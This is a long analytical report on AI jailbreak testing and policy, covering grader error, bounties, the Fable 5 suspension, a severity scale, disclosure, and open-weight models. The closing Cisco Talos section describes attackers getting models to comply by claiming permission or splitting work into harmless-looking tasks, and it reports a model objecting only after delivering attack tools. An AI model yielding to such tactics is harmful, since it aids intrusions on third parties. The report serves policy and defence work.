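Large tests rely on automated graders, which make mistakes. To check theirs, Timm and colleagues had five members of FAR.AI's red team read 600 replies and decide which gave real help. The grader had missed 23.6% of the replies that gave real help and wrongly counted 2.3% of the rest as successes.

These rates allow a correction. If a jailbreak truly succeeds on a share t of requests, the grader should report

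observed rate = 0.764t + 0.023(1 − t)

For an observed rate of 60%, this gives t = (0.60 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023), or about 78%. Such an attack would have exceeded FAR.AI's 75% threshold, even though its observed rate was well below it.

The correction assumes that the human readers were right and that the grader makes the same errors on this jailbreak as it did on the 600 replies. Both assumptions could be wrong. The readers were experts in red-teaming, not in chemistry or biology, and the grader's errors varied by subject. It missed a third of the real successes in biology and 11% in cyber, and it counted no failures as successes in either. Correcting an observed success rate of 60% for those errors gives 90% in biology and 68% in cyber.

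Two thirds of the replies came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini, and the team picked these so that the grader had called about half of them successes. In an ordinary run the proportions could be very different, which would change the share of real successes that the grader misses. Another way to estimate the true rate is to use how often each of the grader's verdicts was correct. Among the replies from these two models, about 97% of those the grader called successes were real successes, and so were about 28% of those it called failures. For an observed rate of 60%, that gives 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.28, or about 69%. The true rate is probably above 60%, but the data don't show whether it is nearer 70% or 80%.

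The formula also fails for the highest scores. Under it, a jailbreak that always worked would score only 76.4%, so the replies to any variant that scored higher must have been easier to grade than average. Overall, though, the errors mean that FAR.AI is more likely to have undercounted universal jailbreaks on the weak models than to have overcounted them.

The grader's high miss rate casts little doubt on the zeros for the strong models. The remaining 200 replies were a random sample from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and after a second review the readers found no real successes among them, which suggests there were few for the grader to miss.

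Neither the grader nor the readers checked whether the answers were scientifically correct. Timm and colleagues doubt that checking would change the ranking, citing recent research in which jailbreaks did less damage to the answers of more capable models. But the jailbreak count includes any detailed, relevant answer, so it doesn't measure uplift.

### Bug bounties and public contests

Companies can recruit adaptive attackers through a bug bounty, a standing offer of money to outsiders who report a flaw. Software companies have used bug bounties for years. Participants can spend weeks on one model, try ideas the company never considered, and adjust attacks that nearly work.

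Bounties also give a rough indication of how much work a jailbreak takes. When Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak of its 2026 classifiers, the participants found none. If any of them had known how to find one with much less than $35,000 worth of work, they would probably have claimed the money. But an unclaimed bounty shows little if few capable people tried for it, so a company should publish the hours participants spent and the attempts they made, as well as any jailbreaks they found. A state intelligence service would not report a jailbreak for any sum a company is likely to offer.

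The largest recent set of figures comes from a prize contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. It drew 4,508 red-teamers, who made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models without knowing which model they were attacking. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Participants' skill varied widely. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 successes each. The overall rate combines their results with those of the many who never succeeded. A safeguard that stops the typical contestant may therefore do little against the best ones.

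### From a test result to a claim about risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm is likely, and a figure like "seven expert hours" doesn't measure that. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out a process for getting closer to an answer. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests and then judges whether the safeguards, evidence and plans are enough. AISI wants third parties to gather some of the evidence, for instance through bug bounties, or to assess what the developer has gathered. Stating the requirement first matters because a developer could otherwise run its tests and then set the requirement to match the results.

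The next step is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises an example for safeguards against misuse, which AISI worked on with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. In the example, an imaginary developer has red-teamers attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort a malicious user would need to get past them. Because it is hard to test everything at once, the team tests some parts separately and combines the results. It then feeds the estimate into an uplift model, which calculates how far the extra effort would reduce real misuse. This calculation also requires estimates of what the AI could do without safeguards and who might try to misuse it.

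Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year would try to use a model to build a weapon, and that without safeguards the model would raise each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. That would mean one extra weapon a year on average. If safeguards made 95% of these people give up before they got any help, there would be one extra weapon every 20 years. If only 80% gave up, there would be one every five years.

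Red-teaming can estimate how many hours a jailbreak takes, but it can't show whether 80% or 95% of attackers would give up after that many hours. Few people try to build such weapons, and those who abandon the attempt seldom explain why. The number of attackers is just as uncertain. The final risk estimate is therefore much less precise than the test results that go into it. The method is still better than listing the test results alone, because it exposes each assumption. A critic who thinks only half of the attackers would give up can change that number and see how the risk estimate changes. AISI has put an interactive version of the model online for this purpose.

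A safety case also has to describe the product that people will use. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, but it didn't supply the release-candidate configurations until 6 November, after SecureBio had reported weak refusals with the classifiers off. SecureBio then had a week to test those configurations before it delivered its final report on 13 November. It also received a version with no biological safeguards, which testers need to estimate how much harm a jailbroken model could do.

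In AISI's example, the developer therefore keeps testing or keeps a bounty open after release. If outsiders start finding universal jailbreaks in two hours instead of twenty, the developer recalculates the risk using the new figure. Once the risk passes a level that the developer set in advance, it has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Two companies that set different levels could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to keep the same model on sale.

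## When a jailbreak is serious enough to act on

In June 2026 the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic and the government had no shared way to judge how serious it was.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5. It had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by its own researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening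 or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Politico reported in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not agree to pull the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei that this was a "bad decision".

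The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It placed both models under export controls everywhere outside the United States and for all foreign nationals inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic would need a licence before any of these people, including its own foreign employees, could use the models. PYMNTS reported the threatened penalty in *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5, although Anthropic's older models stayed available.

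The Commerce Department led the technical talks that followed. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the national cyber director also took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained its new classifier to block Amazon's technique. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after about 18 days offline.

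Lutnick announced that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Before then, the government had not claimed a general power to approve AI models. Around the same time, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A person familiar with the Fable order had already described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

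### Why the government acted

Most of the government's reasons come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). A White House official told Politico that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Another official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none was more capable than Mythos.

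Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and thought a fast fix or pause would have prevented the order. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company's conduct had damaged trust. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the order reluctant and denied that it was related to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

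Suspected Chinese access may have been another reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. Restricting foreign users makes more sense as a response to that concern than to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as well.

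The government had a reasonable case for a short pause. The warning came from a large cloud provider that stood to lose money if Anthropic's product failed. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards. If the technique could reach those abilities, attackers might have copied it over the weekend. Even without being sure, officials could reasonably want the model offline while they checked. But this argument justifies a pause of a few days more easily than one of 18 days, especially once Anthropic had tested the finding.

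### What weaker models could do

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had obtained nothing that other models couldn't provide. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified them. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. On the day of the order, Anthropic had already described the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

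Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

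Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what others could have obtained with the same technique. Even if a small model can find a known flaw, the technique might still have gotten something harder from Fable 5. Anthropic's staff also knew that the code contained those flaws, whereas an attacker searching new code would not. A better test would apply the technique to tasks that only Mythos can do and count how many succeed. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it hasn't published figures from such a test.

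Anthropic also focused on what the jailbreak had revealed, while officials focused on what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic warned that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no leading developer could release a new model, because all their safeguards have some weakness. But if a government can act only after someone has demonstrated harm, it may have to wait until an attacker does so.

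### What the public never saw

Outsiders have had to judge this dispute from summaries because neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's assessment of it is public. Lutnick's letter did not give Anthropic specific details of the concern. By the end of that Friday, the government had given the company only verbal evidence, and the company was relying on a report it believed was the basis for the order.

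In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department on 18 June for its legal authority, the factual basis for the order and an explanation of its technical evaluation. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. No other department had to sign off, because an order of this type doesn't go through the review that an ordinary export licence does. When lawmakers asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

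That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI praised both the original safeguards and the new ones. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, or it may have thought the safeguards were strong but Mythos was too dangerous for any safeguards then available. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the evaluation. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that the government had acted "with no published criteria, without notice, based on a third party claim".

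### A scale for severity

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a standard for grading jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Before the proposal, developers had no agreed way to decide which findings to fix first, and governments had no agreed way to decide when to step in. Anthropic had published a first draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

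Developers need such a scale because they can't eliminate jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof shows that a working prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it. So although every model has jailbreaks, some can matter far more than others.

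The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Other tools or models can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the same technique works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
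| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted tester is keeping it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at handling language models. A jailbreak that gives an expert hacker valuable help but requires weeks of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain. If the model lists 50 vulnerabilities and only two are real, an attacker still needs an expert to pick out those two.

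Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

Adding scores makes sense on a scale like this if the underlying factors multiply. Suppose the expected harm is roughly the capability gained (G) times the number of uses (B), the ease of each attack (W) and the chance that attackers get hold of the technique (D). Then

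log(G × B × W × D) = log G + log B + log W + log D

so a sum of scores tracks the logarithm of the harm. The draft departs from strict multiplication in one respect. In a product, a zero for any factor makes the whole product zero, but on the scale only a zero for capability gain does that. This is sensible, because a secret technique can leak, and a technique that works on a single vulnerability can still be disastrous if that vulnerability is in software everyone uses.

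Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. An expert-level jailbreak that one trusted tester keeps secret could get the same total as a much less useful one that is widely shared online. A developer would want to treat them differently, fixing the public one today and the secret one before anyone else finds it.

### Raising a level and lowering one

Graders can raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software; no quick fix is possible; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open weakness.

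This rule stops a company from calculating an embarrassing level and then lowering it. But the company can still be lenient when it assigns the four scores, which is harder to spot. The draft also doesn't specify who may raise a level, so it wouldn't have settled whether the NSA's opinion could override Anthropic's in June.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with an example in which someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a real vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The vulnerability was in Log4j, software that many other programs use to keep records.

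Suppose this happens in December 2021, before any other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The capability gain is large, because the attacker learns something available nowhere else. If the technique works only for this vulnerability, it scores 0 for breadth, which lowers the total. But Log4Shell was new, serious and present in a lot of software, and a flaw like that justifies raising the level.

If the same jailbreak happened today and the model gave the same answer, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. Scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be CJS-0.

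A score therefore goes out of date. A jailbreak that is serious in January may be trivial by December because competitors have caught up, even if the developer never fixed it. This saves developers from fixing flaws that no longer matter, but it also gives a slow developer a reason to wait. Graders also have to agree on which other tools count as alternatives. If two companies each released a model with the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, each could cite the other's model as the alternative, and both jailbreaks would score zero.

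On this scale, the disagreement over Fable 5 was almost entirely about capability gain. The Amazon technique would score high for ease, by Moussouris's account, and for discoverability, because press coverage soon made it easy to find. On Anthropic's evidence the capability gain was zero, which makes the finding CJS-0. If officials were right that the technique unlocked dangerous capabilities, it might have rated near the top of the scale. The two sides could have spent their first day testing the capability gain.

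Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that gives an attacker no new capability is not scored further. This rule is convenient for Anthropic, which wrote the draft just after arguing that Amazon's finding offered attackers nothing new. It is still a good rule, because such a jailbreak embarrasses the company but does no extra harm.

### What a score can't settle

Security specialists have learned some of the limits of severity scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which they have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS became a poor guide to which flaws to fix, because it ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS. Another system, which estimates the chance that attackers will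 exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, can give organisations the same protection as CVSS for about an eighth of the work.

Similarly, none of the jailbreak scale's axes measures whether criminals are using a technique, although Anthropic's example of the worst kind of jailbreak is one that someone is using to attack power grids or banks. The scale also gives a technique the same grade wherever the model is deployed, even though a jailbreak of a shop's customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that can change a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber expects that deployers will have to adjust the grade for this themselves, and that most won't.

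A jailbreak's severity level also doesn't determine the response to it. Anthropic has promised to start deploying protections immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to have staff watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But it hasn't proposed a level at which a company must withdraw a model or a government may order the withdrawal. Officials and Anthropic could have agreed that Amazon's finding was a CJS-2 and still disagreed about the suspension.

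On 10 November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry scale for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira describes it as another CVSS-style system, which grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble the first three of Anthropic's axes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all belong to the Forum, whereas Anthropic did not name OpenAI among the partners for its own draft. If all three supported the Forum's scale, a grade would be more likely to mean the same thing at each company. But the Forum is an industry body, so its grades would not oblige a government to act or to hold back.

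The scores also depend on who assigns them. Developers know the most about their models, but a high score hurts their reputation and may lead to a recall. People who find jailbreaks may be tempted to score them too high, because a serious finding earns more money and attention. A government agency has no product to sell, but officials may distrust a company for reasons unrelated to the jailbreak, as they distrusted Anthropic in June. Small differences add up, so if two graders differ by one point on every axis in the same direction, their totals differ by four.

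The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that an independent body should own the scale, for the same reason that software makers shouldn't grade their own flaws. It favours OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits to bias. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies instead hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could settle a disagreement between two of its members, but a government that believed it had proof of a threat would have little reason to defer to that body.

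Secret evidence makes arbitration even harder. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile group is already using a technique but be unable to say so without exposing its source. It could still publish its score on each axis and withhold the evidence. If the NSA had published a score of 3 for the capability gain in Amazon's finding and Anthropic had published a 0, the public would have known what the argument was about. Independent experts with security clearances could then examine both sides' evidence and report which score they found more convincing. An emergency order could expire after a week or so unless the government had submitted its evidence to these experts. This would let officials act quickly without leaving a company to argue against a case it hadn't seen.

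### Reporting a jailbreak

All of this depends on the finding reaching someone who can grade it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that it often doesn't. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers.

They describe very different routes at different companies as of August 2026:

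| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, for weapons jailbreaks | Bug bounty, open to accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement; the company grades findings by criteria that applicants can't see |
| Anthropic, for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open programme on the reporting platform HackerOne | No non-disclosure agreement and no payment; researchers may publish once they agree on timing, and may tell other developers |
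| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | No way to describe the technique and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No promise of action |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

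Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak requires long-term work across many fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports their view, because Anthropic blocked the reported technique in less than three weeks, though the fix also caused more false positives.

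Non-disclosure agreements can legitimately keep a working technique away from criminals until the developer has fixed it, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's go much further. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has already resolved, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, findings and communications. Neither clearly lets a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. A researcher whose technique works on both companies' models may therefore have to choose between one company's bounty and protecting the other's users. Researchers who refuse to sign have no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak, and some publish on social media instead.

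The law discourages researchers from testing for jailbreaks and companies from keeping careful records of the jailbreaks reported to them. Researchers usually break a company's terms of use when they try to obtain harmful answers, and the legal protection that companies offer to people who report ordinary software flaws may not cover jailbreaks. For companies, the risk is that an injured person could later use the records in court as evidence of negligence.

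According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers also dispute how serious FAR.AI's findings are. They listen to FAR.AI, but they decide for themselves when to fix the problems and don't guarantee that they will. An independent researcher without FAR.AI's contacts has even less influence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each company to publish its grading criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and to let researchers appeal to such an expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign the decision, which would appear in public statistics. These measures wouldn't prevent a company from grading too leniently, but they would make it public.

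In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at once. The researcher who reported the flaw would stay silent for a limited time while the developers worked on a fix, and could then publish and receive a bounty. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center in the United States began passing reports to the companies concerned. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released a tool, FLARE-AI, that sends reports of AI flaws into that system, though companies don't have to respond to them.

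The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to reveal how much they actually share. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. These arrangements don't help the person who found the jailbreak, and they leave the developer to decide which jailbreaks are significant.

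A clearinghouse might have changed what happened in June. Amazon could have sent its report there, and Anthropic and the government would have received it at the same time, with a grade from someone who worked for neither. But careful grading could easily take several days, because it would mean repeating the attack, trying it on harder tasks and running the same tasks on other models. Officials gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to act, so they might not have waited for the grade.

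## Whether strong safeguards matter when weaker models are in reach

In June 2026 Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that other models could do what the jailbroken model had done. Critics use the same fact to argue against strict safeguards. If an attacker can switch models, a safeguard blocks only what the guarded model can do and the best poorly guarded model can't. Uren (2026) makes this argument about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Uren writes that ordinary hacking no longer needs a leading model, and that the safeguards on open-weight models are weak and easy to remove. Uren therefore calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems.

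### An example with three models

Suppose three models could help a criminal break into a company. Model A is the most capable and has strong safeguards. Model B is slightly less capable and has weak safeguards. Model C is the least capable, but anyone can download it. A would raise the criminal's chance of success by 50 percentage points, B by 40 and C by 30. If A's safeguards were perfect and switching models were effortless, the criminal would use B, so the safeguards would cut this uplift from 50 points to 40. If B also had perfect safeguards, the uplift would fall to 30. The developers of A and B could not cut it further, because the criminal could still use C.

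Switching isn't free, however, and some models are riskier to use than others. An attacker who takes this into account would compare

expected gain = (added chance of success × value of the break-in) − cost of getting help − (chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught)

The figures below are invented. They assume that the break-in is worth $100,000 and that getting caught costs the criminal the equivalent of $50,000.

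| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of success | 50 points | 40 points | 30 points |
| Cost of jailbreaking the model or setting it up | $15,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Chance of getting caught through the model | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Expected gain | $25,000 | $34,000 | $27,000 |

The criminal still chooses B. If B's developer copies A's safeguards, the expected gain from B falls to $15,000 and the criminal moves to C.

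An attacker's best choice depends on how much they stand to gain. With these costs, someone with less than $10,000 to gain does best to give up, although an unguarded A would have been worth using. From $10,000 to $30,000 the best choice is C, and from $30,000 to $190,000 it is B. Above that, the attacker does best to pay to jailbreak A, because ten extra points are worth more than the added cost and risk. A's safeguards therefore stop the attackers with the least to gain, fail to stop those with the most, and send the rest to other models. The displacement argument is about this middle group, and its strength depends on how good the freely available models are and whether attackers actually switch.

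### What disappears when a developer releases the weights

Publishing a model's weights removes every safeguard that runs outside the model, and further training can cheaply remove its built-in refusals. The developer also can't fix a weakness it learns about later, because it doesn't control the copies. In June the US government got Fable 5 taken offline within hours, but no order could do that to a model people have already saved on their own machines.

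Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, so a jailbreak that takes an expert five hours on a closed model would take about 20 minutes on an open-weight one. AISI found that open-weight models took about as long to jailbreak as the less well-defended closed ones. Expert time probably understates the difference, though. A jailbreak of a closed model works only until the developer blocks it, and each user has to apply it where the developer can monitor them. Once one person has removed the refusals from an open-weight model, that person can share the altered copy, and others can use it without a jailbreak.

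Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. In the hacking tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after the testers retried a few times.

Size still limits who can run the best of these models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. For now, most people who want a model of this size have to rent it from a host or rent the servers to run it. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 running on a desktop.

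### What can survive release

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal dangerous information that the model never learned. Filtering the training data is therefore the main safeguard that still works after someone downloads the model, provided that they can't easily train it on the missing information.

In 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues took the models they had trained without certain biology texts and tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models protected only by safety methods applied after pretraining. Three hundred million tokens is roughly 2,500 books, so an attacker would need a large collection of dangerous text as well as computing power and skill. However, the models were small, and AISI considers it unclear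 how precisely filtering can remove harmful abilities in practice.

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The best public evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 that used much more computing for post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the exercises used for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Before releasing the weights, the company removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

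Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. It gave each the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and asked it to write a working exploit. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new model therefore kept most of the hacking ability that its extra training had added.

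An attacker could regain some of the lost ability by making more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the unfiltered model would succeed on about 54% of single attempts and the released model on about 43%. The released model would solve 89% of the tasks in four attempts and 94% in five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the model would probably still fail some of them however many times the attacker tried. The comparison also covers only the model as released. Someone with enough computing power could retrain it on security tasks, and the 9.5-point drop doesn't indicate how long that would take.

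*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it didn't want to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest aim than making the model safe. Moonshot also argued that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But that comparison ignores safeguards. Developers of closed models offer their strongest hacking abilities behind filters or only to vetted users, while an open-weight model with similar abilities has neither restriction.

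### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI has measured the gap in months by comparing the release date of a new open model with that of a closed model that performs about as well. Its July study used 70 short hacking tasks, some suited to a novice with a technical background and others to an expert with more than ten years' experience. It also used simulated networks where a model had to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

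On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind closed ones. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and a model can stall because of poor planning as well as poor hacking. The networks also had no defenders watching for intruders.

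The open models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker looking for any vulnerable company could therefore try the same easy technique on about 45 targets with DeepSeek for the price of trying it on one with Opus. The lower price doesn't help against a target that only a stronger model could break into.

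The next open models improved quickly. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither model completed the hardest one (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

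This is the best evidence for the displacement argument. About five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, anyone could download a model that did as well on these tests, even though its developer had removed some of its hacking training. The result doesn't prove that Kimi equals Mythos 5 at finding previously unknown flaws, which is a different skill from working through a network. AISI also judges that the gap has broadly held since July, because closed models have kept improving.

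Safeguards on closed models might help maintain the gap. Developers can train a new model partly on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's classifiers keep advanced hacking answers out of such training data, which would explain why Kimi K3 matched Western models on ordinary tests but not at writing exploits. If so, the advantage was brief, since K3.1 Pro scored far higher than K3 on Moonshot's exploit test, and Moonshot attributed its model's hacking ability to its own training material.

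### What attackers do

Many attackers have had no need to leave well-guarded models for poorly guarded ones, which is the shift that believers in displacement would expect. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, examined records of AI conversations that attackers had left on computers and found no elaborate jailbreaks. Attackers usually just claimed to own the system they were attacking or to have permission to test it, and the model complied. Some divided a project into harmless-looking tasks, and others saved a standing claim of permission so that they wouldn't have to repeat it.

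The records include cases in which safeguards came too late or sent the attacker elsewhere:

- A person with little programming knowledge asked for software to flood websites with traffic. The model raised objections only after it had delivered the basic tools, by which time the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.
- A Spanish-speaking attacker met refusals while looking for flaws in an app on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to a model without refusals. In at least one later attack, the attacker's AI agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users.
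- A group attacking organisations mostly in Southeast Asia split its campaigns among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles, so that no single agent had the full plan. Talos found almost no sign of refusals.

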